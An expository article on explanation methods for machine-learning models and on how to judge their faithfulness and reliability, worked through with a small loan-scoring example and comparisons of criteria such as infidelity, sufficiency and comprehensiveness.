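# Reliability of explanation methods for machine-learning models

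## What explanation methods do and why their output needs checking

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a trained machine-learning model and produces a statement about why the model gave a particular output. Most such methods are *post hoc*, meaning that people apply them after training the model. Doctors, lenders, regulators and engineers use the results to decide whether to trust a prediction, to find faults in a model, or to tell someone why a decision went against them. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey of 118 firms, found that 81% of the firms already using AI used some explainability method. But an explanation can be wrong about the model, and users may not be able to tell by looking at it.

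### The thing to be explained

A trained model is a function that takes a list of numbers describing a case, called features, and returns one number, called the score. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write this function as $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathbb{R}$. For a lender, the features might be facts from a credit file, and the score might measure the risk that the applicant will not repay. During training, an algorithm adjusts the function's internal numbers until its scores fit the outcomes of past loans.

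Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and often nobody could read it. The most common type of model in the UK survey, at 32% of reported uses, was gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. A neural network can contain millions of variables, which *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes as "intricately connected in a large web of dependent behaviours". The model's owner can inspect every one of those numbers but lacks a description of the model short enough to reason with. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) observes that a simple model is its own best explanation, whereas a complex one needs a simpler stand-in. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) concedes that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it is a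 complete description of the model. Any explanation short enough to read therefore leaves something out, and what it includes may be false.

A loan model small enough to read in full makes the methods easier to compare. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe one with four possible problems in an applicant's record: a short credit history, high utilisation (the applicant is using most of the available credit), a delinquency (a missed payment) and many recent inquiries from other lenders. A short history and high utilisation add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. The delinquency adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. If each problem counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, then

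$$s = 4 \times \text{history} \times \text{utilisation} + 3 \times \text{delinquency} + 2.5 \times \text{inquiries}.$$

Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores above 6. An applicant with all four problems scores 9.5 and is refused. Because the formula is visible, we can check whether each explanation of that refusal is right. A lender whose model uses a thousand decision trees has no simple formula to check explanations against.

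### The main kinds of explanation

A *local surrogate* is a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single input. The best-known is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with some of the facts switched off, and runs the model on each. It then fits a short linear formula to the resulting scores, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. They depend heavily on how quickly the weights fall off as copies become less like the original. If LIME counts only the original and the four copies with a single fact changed, the loan model yields coefficients of 4 for history, 4 for utilisation, 3 for the delinquency and 2.5 for the inquiries. If it counts all sixteen combinations of facts equally, history and utilisation drop to 2 each, moving from the top of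 the ranking to the bottom.

SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, belongs to a family called *feature attribution*: it gives every feature a number for its contribution to the output. It borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a team's winnings among the players. Start from the model's average output, when none of the applicant's facts are known. Reveal the facts one at a time and record how far each one moves the score. The order affects the result, so average over all orders:

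$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the features in $S$ are known. One variant starts from an approved reference applicant instead of the average. On the loan model, with a reference applicant who has none of the four problems, whichever of history and utilisation comes second brings in the whole 4, so over all orders each receives 2. The delinquency receives 3 and the inquiries 2.5, and the four numbers add up to 9.5. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed this variant for choosing the reasons that a lender gives to refused applicants. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, a notice with room for two reasons would then carry the delinquency and the inquiries, although correcting either the history or the utilisation would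 lower the score by more than correcting either of those.

*Gradient methods* also produce attributions, but they work from the slope of the function: how much the score would change if one feature moved a tiny amount. They suit neural networks, where slopes are cheap to compute, and are of little use for decision trees, whose output moves in steps. The plain slope can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then goes flat; at any input on the flat part the slope is zero, and the feature gets no credit for the climb. A lender's network might behave this way if risk rose with utilisation up to 80% and then levelled off. An applicant at 95% would see utilisation marked as irrelevant. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual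 input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The attributions then sum to the difference between the two outputs, as Shapley values do, but the two methods can divide that total differently. Suppose the joint penalty were the smaller of two numbers, 1 for a short history and 3 for excess utilisation, each measured from a baseline of 0. Integrated Gradients would attribute the whole penalty to history, while the Shapley rule would split it equally between the two features. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey make the stronger, general claim that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

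A *rationale* is a set of features picked out as the ones that mattered, without numbers attached. In text, these are usually highlighted words. For the loan, one rationale is short history, high utilisation and delinquency, because those three problems alone give a score of 7, which is still a refusal. The delinquency and the inquiries have the highest Shapley values, but together they give only 5.5, so the lender would have approved an application with just those two problems.

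A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the outcome. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a lender telling an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. Ideally the change is the smallest that works, but they recommend offering several because some facts are easier to alter than others. In the scoring example, low utilisation would have brought the score down to 5.5 and secured the loan, and so would a longer credit history. An applicant can pay down a credit card fairly soon but has to wait for a longer credit history. The method only requires running the model on altered applications, not access to its internals.

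Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look inside a neural network for a circuit, a group of internal units and connections that together carry out some step of the computation. In a network that had learned the loan formula, they might find a unit that became active only for applicants with both a short history and high utilisation, and trace its connection to the final score. This would reveal the interaction that a list of four attributions hides. Some writers distinguish this work from post-hoc explanation. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, treat the two alike for their purposes because a circuit-level account is also a description recovered from a trained model and can be accurate or inaccurate.

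Finally, there are *explanations in words*. A lender that uses a large language model to assess applications can ask it for its reasons, or read its chain of thought, the working it wrote out before answering. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) likens these self-explanations to surrogates, because a reader can use them to predict the model's behaviour on similar inputs. In a newer technique, the natural language autoencoder, one component turns a model's internal activity into a description in words and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a description may read well and be false, such as one that says the model is deciding to soften bad news. It also warns that a text that permits a perfect reconstruction may be a code that no human can follow.

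### One decision or the whole model

Most of these methods can give *local* explanations, which cover a single input or inputs close to it, while a *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. The UK survey found that both kinds were widely used. Among firms using AI, 72% reported using feature importance, a general ranking of a model's features, and 64% reported using Shapley values.

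An explanation that is right locally can be wrong globally, and vice versa. Utilisation was worth 4 points to the refused applicant, but it is worth nothing to anyone with a long credit history. The narrow LIME surrogate matches the model exactly on the application and on every copy with one fact changed, but when history and utilisation both change, it predicts a score of 1.5 where the model gives 5.5. Ribeiro and colleagues asked only for local fidelity, arguing that globally faithful explanations that people can understand remain hard to find for complex models. That limitation is reasonable, but a person who receives a local explanation may not know how far it applies.

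### Convincing and true

Suppose the lender's system sends the applicant this explanation: "Your income is too low for the amount you requested." The explanation is false, because the formula doesn't include income, and doubling the applicant's income would leave the score at 9.5. Most people would still accept it, since lenders do care about income and the applicant may well have worried about it beforehand.

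The sentence has *plausibility*, meaning that people find it convincing, but it lacks *faithfulness*, which means, roughly, that what an explanation claims about the model is true. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses this difference for language models, since fluent text can persuade readers while hiding a model's dependence on spurious correlations. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. US lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of that rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The bureau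 withdrew its separate guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but according to Shanklin and colleagues this requirement still stands.

The notice that lists the delinquency and the inquiries is a subtler case than the invented remark about income. Both factors did raise the score by the amounts SHAP reports, and they are the largest shares of the total. But an applicant who concludes that they are the obstacles most worth removing is mistaken, because correcting either one alone still leaves a refusal. If the credit bureau had recorded the utilisation wrongly, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

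People who receive explanations are poorly equipped to catch such failures because they can usually judge only whether an explanation is plausible. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found a language model's self-explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* describes an experiment on credit decisions that tested whether participants could spot errors in the data or in the algorithm's logic. The form of explanation changed how well they judged the decisions, and its effect depended on the type of error. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, argue that developers should therefore test an explanation's faithfulness before assessing anything else about it. This test is a technical comparison between the explanation and the model, and developers can do it without involving users.

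### Three separate questions

The lender can check whether the model is accurate by comparing scores with what borrowers later did, but it can't use repayment records to check whether a given explanation is true of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing, yet LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier's accuracy rested on an accident of the data.

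A true explanation of an accurate model may still mislead people about the world. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, cites a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia very well and rated asthma patients as low risk. Doctors had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, and the extra attention kept more of them alive. "Asthma lowered the score" would be a faithful explanation of the prediction, but it would be dangerous to give asthma patients less care because of it. Oh and Jin argue that making models more accurate or explanations more faithful cannot solve this problem, because neither accuracy nor faithfulness measures whether the model works the way the world does.

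The *reliability* of an explanation method is how often it gives explanations that are true of the model, over the cases it is meant for. One striking example cannot show how reliable a method is. When an explanation looks absurd, the model may have learned something absurd, or the method may have described a sensible model wrongly. Sundararajan and colleagues found that none of the empirical tests they could think of distinguished the two. A lender that sends out thousands of refusal notices will not investigate each one, so it depends on the method's error rate, whether or not anyone has measured it. In 2022 Watson complained that the vast majority of explanation methods came with no estimate of that rate.

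## What it takes for an explanation to be faithful

Counting an explanation method's errors requires first deciding what makes an explanation wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) started from the intuition that a faithful explanation accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They found no agreement on what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two such processes. Researchers had each devised tests for the properties they thought a good explanation should have, and these tests differed.

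### Why asking people does not work

Jacovi and Goldberg reject the simplest test of faithfulness, which is to ask people whether an explanation is a good one. They argue that anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and that everyone else can assess only its plausibility. They give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and assumes that the explanation describes how the model really reached its prediction.

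An explanation that matches reasons people marked in advance is not necessarily faithful. Annotators mark the evidence that ought to settle a question, and the model may have used something else, especially when it got the answer wrong. As Oh and Jin point out, a match with outside annotations supports the explanation only if the model already tracks whatever the annotators were describing. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets with human-marked evidence and found a case where agreement with that evidence and a deletion test favored different explanations. A network processed reports of clinical trials using *attention* weights, which set how much each word counts when the network combines them. The high-attention words matched the marked evidence far better than the high-gradient words did, scoring 0.506 against 0.016 on a scale where 1 is a perfect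 match. Yet deleting the high-attention words left the network's confidence practically unchanged, while deleting the high-gradient words lowered it slightly. The network was poor at the task, so this result is only weak evidence about attention in general.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against judging explanations by how well people perform with them. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust predictions that came with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

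### Three assumptions behind the usual tests

If people can't recognise a faithful explanation, researchers need a property of the model they can check instead. Jacovi and Goldberg traced the existing tests of faithfulness to three assumptions, which they described without endorsing.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If so, a method that explains two identically behaving models differently must be wrong about at least one of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter used this idea against attention by training models that copied another model's predictions but produced different attention weights. The assumption also justifies testing a surrogate by counting how often its predictions match the model's, a measure called *fidelity*. When an explanation can't make predictions itself, people can read it and try to predict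 what the model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* builds its test for language models in this way. An observer predicts the model's answer to a related question, with and without having seen the explanation, and a faithful explanation should make the observer more accurate. This doesn't conflict with the objection to human judgement, because the observer's opinion of the explanation doesn't affect the result.

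The weakness of the model assumption is that different computations can produce the same results. In the loan model from the previous section, replacing $4 \times \text{history} \times \text{utilisation}$ with $4 \times \text{history}^2 \times \text{utilisation}$ leaves the scores of all sixteen possible applications unchanged, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. For the applicant with all four problems, the Shapley rule still gives history and utilisation 2 points each. Integrated Gradients gives them 2 each under the original formula but about 2.67 and 1.33 under the new one, so it fails by the model assumption. But it may have described both formulas correctly, because it follows the function between 0 and 1, where they differ. Whether it failed depends on whether values between 0 and 1, such as half a missed payment, count as inputs.

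The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, researchers can test an explanation method by changing an input slightly and looking for cases where the decision stays the same but the explanation changes. One case is enough to show that the method is not always faithful, but showing that it is always faithful would mean checking a vast number of inputs. The assumption can fail. For example, a decision tree might split applicants at 80% utilisation, so that those at 79% and 81% go down different branches and get the same score based on different facts. An accurate explanation would have to change between the two.

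The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. *Erasure* tests rely on it. In these tests, researchers delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and expect the decision to change, or delete the lowest-ranked ones and expect it to stay the same. The joint penalty for history and utilisation in the loan model violates this assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that the assumption has drawn justified criticism, and conclude only that heat maps of important words can be faithful "under certain circumstances". They argue for grading a method's faithfulness instead of passing or failing it, since strict versions of all these tests will nearly always find a failure.

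### The tests as formulas

A *faithfulness criterion* turns one of these tests into a score. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for input $x$, and let $\phi$ be a list of attributions, one for each feature. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use the attributions to predict how the score will respond when the input changes, and measure the error. If $I$ is the amount subtracted from the input, drawn at random from a distribution $\mu$ that the tester chooses, the *infidelity* of the explanation is

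$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The term $\phi^{\top} I$ is the predicted fall in the score, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. The average squared difference between them is zero for a perfect explanation.

The choice of $\mu$ can determine which explanation has the lower infidelity. For the refused applicant, compare the Shapley values (2, 2, 3, 2.5) with the list (4, 4, 3, 2.5), which records how far the score falls when the applicant corrects each problem alone. If the tester tries each single correction equally often, the second list predicts every fall exactly and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 2. If the tester only tries correcting all four problems at once, the Shapley values correctly predict a fall of 9.5, while the second list predicts 13.5 and has an infidelity of 16.

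Yeh and colleagues proved that this happens generally. When the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time, the explanation with the lowest infidelity approaches the plain gradient. When one whole feature is removed at a time, the best explanation lists the effect of each removal, and with a particular weighting over groups of features, it is the Shapley value. When the only change is a jump to a fixed baseline, every attribution with the right total is optimal, so an explanation that attributed all 9.5 points to the recent inquiries would score perfectly. Yeh and colleagues present these results as a way to unify existing methods and design new ones, but the results also mean that low infidelity is no evidence for one method over another if the tester chose the changes for which that method is optimal.

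DeYoung and colleagues proposed two criteria for rationales. Write $R$ for the selected features, $x^{R}$ for the input with only those features kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input with them removed. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

Here $s$ is the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted. Sufficiency should be low, because the selected features should support the prediction on their own, and comprehensiveness should be high, because removing those features should lower the model's confidence. For methods that score each word instead of selecting a set, DeYoung and colleagues take the top-ranked words, as many as human annotators marked on average in that dataset. They also report averages over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, so that the result doesn't depend on one cut-off.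 They call these criteria a starting point and say that how best to measure faithfulness is an open question.

### When two criteria disagree

Suppose a classifier gives the review "Wonderful, never boring" a score of 1, meaning certainly positive. It scores "wonderful" alone 0.8 and "never" alone 0.3. Removing "wonderful" leaves "never boring", which scores 0.7. Removing "never" leaves "wonderful boring", which scores 0.2. Which single word better explains the original score?

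| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| never | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both calculated correctly here, but the most important word in the review differs between them. It is "wonderful" by sufficiency, because that word is nearly enough for the prediction by itself, and "never" by comprehensiveness, because the prediction from the full review depends heavily on it.

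This example relies on an awkward word, since adding "boring" to "wonderful" lowers the score. Shanklin and colleagues show that disagreement doesn't require one. They construct a model with four features in which adding a feature never lowers the score, along with three explanations of a single output. One explanation comes first on infidelity, another on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. The loan model produces a similar split. A refusal notice with room for two reasons is a rationale of two features, and we can score three possible notices on the risk score itself:

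| Reasons in the notice | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Total effect of correcting each alone (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Short history, delinquency | 6.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Short history, high utilisation | 5.5 | 4 | 8 |

Each column has a different winner. A lender could defend any of the three notices by citing a criterion on which it does best.

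Such reversals also occur with real models. In the *ERASER* results, gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, but attention beat gradients on sufficiency in five. Most of the sufficiency gaps were only about 0.01, so these results are better evidence that the ranking can change with the test than that either method is superior. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that conclusions about faithfulness across the wider literature also vary with the test, the task and the model.

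### Three ways to read the disagreement

To find out where the criteria part ways, Shanklin and colleagues break each one into three choices. The tester chooses the *comparisons*, which are the altered inputs to run through the model. The *assessment* is a rule for marking the model's response to each, and the *aggregation* combines the marks into one number. In symbols,

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega; s)\bigr],$$

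where $e$ is the explanation, $\nu$ is the distribution of comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ is the assessment and $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation. For infidelity, the comparisons are the randomly changed inputs, the assessment is the squared error with a minus sign, and the aggregation is the mean. Comprehensiveness has just one comparison, the input without the rationale, and the assessment is the fall in the score. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria in this form, and each rewritten version ranks every pair of explanations exactly as the original does.

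They then consider what kind of disagreement this is. People might hold *rival concepts* of faithfulness, as they do of fairness, and so disagree about which facts about a model an explanation has to match. Alternatively, the criteria might be *noisy indicators* of one quantity, like two thermometers in the same room. Or they might be *different specifications* of a shared but incomplete requirement. Rival concepts would call for a philosophical argument, while researchers could deal with noise by checking the criteria against each other. If the criteria are different specifications, a lender or auditor has to ask which one suits their intended use.

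Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria are different specifications. All eight judge accuracy by testing an explanation against the model's scores, but they differ in which claim they test and which altered inputs that claim covers. A more direct argument doesn't depend on the eight reconstructions. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and highlighting a word doesn't make one. Highlighting "wonderful" could mean that the word was enough for the prediction or that the prediction depended on it. In the review, the first is nearly true and the second is mostly false.

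This argument works well against the view that the disagreement is noise. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness would give conflicting results for the review even if the tester measured every score perfectly, and their average would measure neither property. Shanklin and colleagues allow that noise may explain some differences, such as those caused by the value a tester substitutes for a removed feature.

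### What a credit notice has to get right

If the right criterion depends on how an explanation is used, it should be possible to derive one for a particular use. Shanklin and colleagues try this for US refusal notices, using the Wells Fargo procedure as their example. That procedure groups related features into factors and names the factors with the largest Shapley shares. They prove that the procedure ranks notices of a given length in the same order as a faithfulness criterion does. To apply that criterion, a tester replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the values of an approved reference applicant. The notice's score is the correlation between the fall in the risk score and the fraction of the notice's reasons that the tester replaced.

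There are good grounds for comparing a refused applicant with a reference applicant who only just qualified. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, which suggests that comparison. The official interpretation of the regulation lists comparison with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark as one acceptable method. The notices are also meant to show applicants where they fell short, and a comparison with an ideal borrower does this badly. The Wells Fargo procedure permits a reference near the pass mark, but its published illustration uses an applicant at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

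The choice of reference can completely change a notice. In the loan example, the notice lists the delinquency and the inquiries when the reference has no problems. If the lender instead uses an approved applicant who has only those two problems and scores 5.5, the shares for both drop to zero, and the notice lists the short history and the high utilisation. If the reference is another approved applicant with a score of 5.5, who has a short history as well as the delinquency and the inquiries, utilisation receives all 4 points. Requiring the reference to be close to the pass mark therefore narrows the choice but still allows different explanations.

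Shanklin and colleagues reach no verdict on how to treat joint effects. Dividing the 4 points between history and utilisation avoids counting them twice. But the regulation doesn't require lenders to report contributions, so it gives no particular reason to rank factors by their shares, and an applicant looking for errors to correct would be better served by knowing the effect of each correction. However, if a penalty applied whenever either of two problems was present, correcting only one would have no effect, so this method would attribute the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues also leave the assessment and the aggregation for future work. On this evidence, an auditor could object to a remote reference applicant but could not call the notice unfaithful merely because it splits joint effects.

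### Behaviour and internal computation

The claim that the criteria share one concept of faithfulness is also limited by how Shanklin and colleagues selected them. They include a criterion only if its assessment uses no information about the model except its scores on the original and altered inputs, so it is unsurprising that every criterion they reconstruct treats faithfulness as a matter of scores. Their own example of a rival concept is the view that the model's internal computation must run through the explanation. That view is outside their scope, and they restrict their conclusion to the criteria within it.

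*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) separates *behavioural faithfulness*, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where the steps of the explanation also match the steps inside the model. The paper defines an explanation as faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's own, so matching outputs is not enough if the algorithms differ.

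Suppose one network has learned to multiply history by utilisation, while another has memorised the scores of all sixteen possible applications. Both give every application the same score, so no criterion based on those scores can tell them apart. Yet the explanation "The model multiplies history by utilisation" is true only of the first network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that several circuits can produce the same input-output behaviour. It adds that a circuit that accounts for average behaviour may leave out a pathway that becomes active only on unusual prompts. Someone checking a model for safety would want to know about that pathway.

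The model's behaviour seems to be what matters to a refused loan applicant. "Your score would fall by 4 if you paid down your card" is equally useful whether the lender's network computes the score by multiplication or from memorised values. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* defends its behavioural definition on the similar ground that people mainly use explanations to predict how a model will treat related inputs.

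Requiring a match at every layer also creates difficulties. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, observe that engineers can often spread a computation over more layers or squeeze it into fewer, so layers need not correspond to meaningful steps. They propose comparing the explanation with the model one component at a time, where a component is any part that the explanation describes. The description must be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what the component does, within a tolerance $\epsilon$:

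$$d\bigl(f, \hat{f}\bigr) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every component } f,$$

where $\hat{f}$ is the reconstruction and $d$ measures the distance between the two. This rules out empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which is true of every component. Gauderis and colleagues say that an explanation that passes also recovers the behaviour of the whole model. That holds exactly when $\epsilon$ is zero, but small errors in many components could add up to a large error in the output. The result also depends on $d$ and on the inputs over which the tester measures it, so looking inside the network doesn't remove the need for a specification.

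Part of the dispute disappears once we separate claims about a model's behaviour from claims about its computation. "Paying down the card would lower the score by 4" is a claim about behaviour, and running the model on an altered application tests it completely. But no set of scores on those sixteen applications can establish that "the model multiplies history by utilisation", because that is a claim about the computation. This distinction extends the reasoning of Shanklin and colleagues beyond the criteria they studied. It would not satisfy someone who agrees with Ayonrinde and Jaburi that a proper explanation must describe the mechanism. That person would accept the statement about the card as true but deny that it explains the decision, so this part of the dispute is about the concept itself. The specification reading is therefore well supported for criteria based on scores, but nobody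 has shown that it covers every use of the word "faithful".

### Interventions and tolerance

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that makes several of these choices explicit. The paper comes from Guide Labs, which trains language models to be interpretable from the start. Under the definition, an attribution method is faithful only relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. An intervention is a change to the input, such as hiding a word, or to a variable inside the model. The definition has two conditions, agreement and validity.

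*Agreement* means that the attributions predict the effect of each intervention before anyone carries it out. If $\Delta$ is the observed change in the output, $\hat{\Delta}$ the predicted change and $\xi$ the tolerance, then

$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi.$$

Infidelity averages errors over many changes, so it can be low even when a few predictions are bad. Faithfulness requires agreement on every intervention in the family.

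In the loan example, suppose the family consists of corrections of one problem at a time in the refused applicant's file. The list (4, 4, 3, 2.5) then predicts every effect exactly, while the Shapley values are wrong by 2 points for history and for utilisation. If we add corrections of two problems at once, keeping the same model and applicant, the list of single effects predicts that correcting history and utilisation together will lower the score by 8, but it falls by 4. The Shapley values predict that fall exactly, and their largest error across the enlarged family is still 2. The smallest worst-case error possible for any list of four numbers is about 1.33, achieved by giving history and utilisation 2.67 each. For the enlarged family, therefore, no attribution is faithful at a tolerance of 1, but the Shapley values are faithful at a tolerance of 2.

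*Validity* means that the interventions produce inputs or internal states of a kind that occurred in the model's training, or that its developers deliberately prepared it for. Deleting words from a sentence can leave a fragment unlike anything in the training data, and the model's response may show only how it handles strange text. Madsen and colleagues avoid this by training their model, Steerling-8B, to fill in hidden words, so inputs with hidden words are ordinary for it. They argue that explanations of conventionally trained models often fail this condition.

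It is debatable whether validity belongs in a definition of faithfulness. An attribution that correctly predicts how a model will respond to a bizarre fragment is right about the model, though it may not describe how the model handles normal text. Validity therefore seems to determine which interventions are worth testing, not whether the explanation is true. The condition also suits a company whose models meet it by design, but it doesn't exclude post-hoc explanation altogether. If a lender's training data includes applicants with every combination of the four problems, correcting one problem produces another ordinary application, so the lender can test an attribution validly without retraining the model.

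For a model to count as inherently interpretable, Madsen and colleagues add the requirement of *nativeness*, which means that the variables named in the explanation must take part in the computation that produces the output. This excludes many findings from *probes*, which are small classifiers trained to detect a concept in a network's internal activity. A probe may detect an applicant's age with high accuracy even if the network never uses that information. They also require the human-readable label on each variable to be accurate. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The attribution for that variable could correctly predict the effect of every intervention, and a reader would still believe that gender played no part.

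## Reliability as a rate, and the ways it comes in degrees

Once a tester has chosen a faithfulness criterion and a tolerance, each explanation either passes or fails. A method's reliability is how often its explanations pass.

### The definition

Let $M$ be an explanation method, $f$ a model and $x$ an input, so that $M(f,x)$ is the method's explanation of the model's output at $x$. Let $\text{err}$ be a criterion that measures how far an explanation is from being true of the model, with 0 for a perfect one. Then

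$$\text{Rel}(M) = \Pr_{(f,x)\sim D}\bigl[\,\text{err}\bigl(M(f,x);\,f,x\bigr) \le \varepsilon\,\bigr],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance and $D$ is the intended domain, written as a probability distribution over pairs of a model and an input. A reliability of 0.9 means that for a pair drawn at random from the domain, the method has a 90% chance of giving an explanation whose error is within the tolerance. $M$ includes the method's settings. LIME with a narrow weighting and LIME with a wide one gave different coefficients for the loan model, so they count as two methods here.

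The closest published definition is in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024), which treats an explanation of a classifier as a region around the input together with a simple classifier meant to imitate the model there. The *local loss* is the share of cases in the region on which the simple classifier and the model disagree. The *explainability loss* is the share of inputs whose local loss is at least $\gamma$, a threshold the user picks. The paper holds the model fixed, and in that case reliability is one minus the explainability loss. The definition above also lets the model vary, because people apply LIME and SHAP to models that didn't exist when the methods came out.

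"Reliability" has other meanings too. Oh and Jin call a model reliable when its predictions match outcomes in the world, and *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) calls an attribution reliable when it hardly changes after a slight change to the input.

### A method simple enough to check by hand

A method might explain a curve by its tangent. At an input $x_0$, the explanation is the line $f(x_0) + f'(x_0)(x - x_0)$, with the claim that this line stays within 0.25 of the model's output for every $x$ within 0.5 of $x_0$.

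If the model is $f(x) = x^2$, the gap between the curve and the line is $(x - x_0)^2$. Within the claimed range the gap never exceeds 0.25, so the method succeeds at every input.

For the model $f(x) = x^3$, the gap is $h^2(3x_0 + h)$, where $h = x - x_0$. It is largest at the end of the range farther from zero, where its size is $0.25\,(3|x_0| + 0.5)$. This is at most 0.25 only when $|x_0| \le 1/6$. If inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the method's reliability on this model is 1/6.

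More generally, if the method claims a range of $r$ on either side and the tolerance is $\varepsilon$, the explanation of $x^3$ passes when

$$|x_0| \le \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{r^2} - r\right).$$

This makes it easy to change one thing at a time.

| Setting | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Original: $x^3$, range 0.5, tolerance 0.25, inputs from −1 to 1 | 1/6 |
| Tolerance raised to 0.5 | 1/2 |
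| Tolerance lowered to 0.125 | 0 |
| Range cut to 0.25 | 1 |
| Inputs from 0.5 to 1 only | 0 |
| Average gap over the range, instead of the largest | 1 |
| Half the models are $x^2$ and half are $x^3$ | 7/12 |

The row on the average gap may be the most surprising. The tangent is no better than before, but good fits at some positions now offset bad fits at others. Shanklin and colleagues list how strictly a claim must hold as one of the choices that the general requirement of faithfulness leaves open. Here, changing that choice alone takes the method from failing at most inputs to passing at all of them.

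Reliability can also drop suddenly as the tolerance is lowered. On $x^2$, the largest gap is exactly 0.25 at every input, so lowering the tolerance from 0.25 to 0.24 takes reliability from 1 to 0. Reliability measured at a single tolerance therefore does not show how close a method is to failing at every input.

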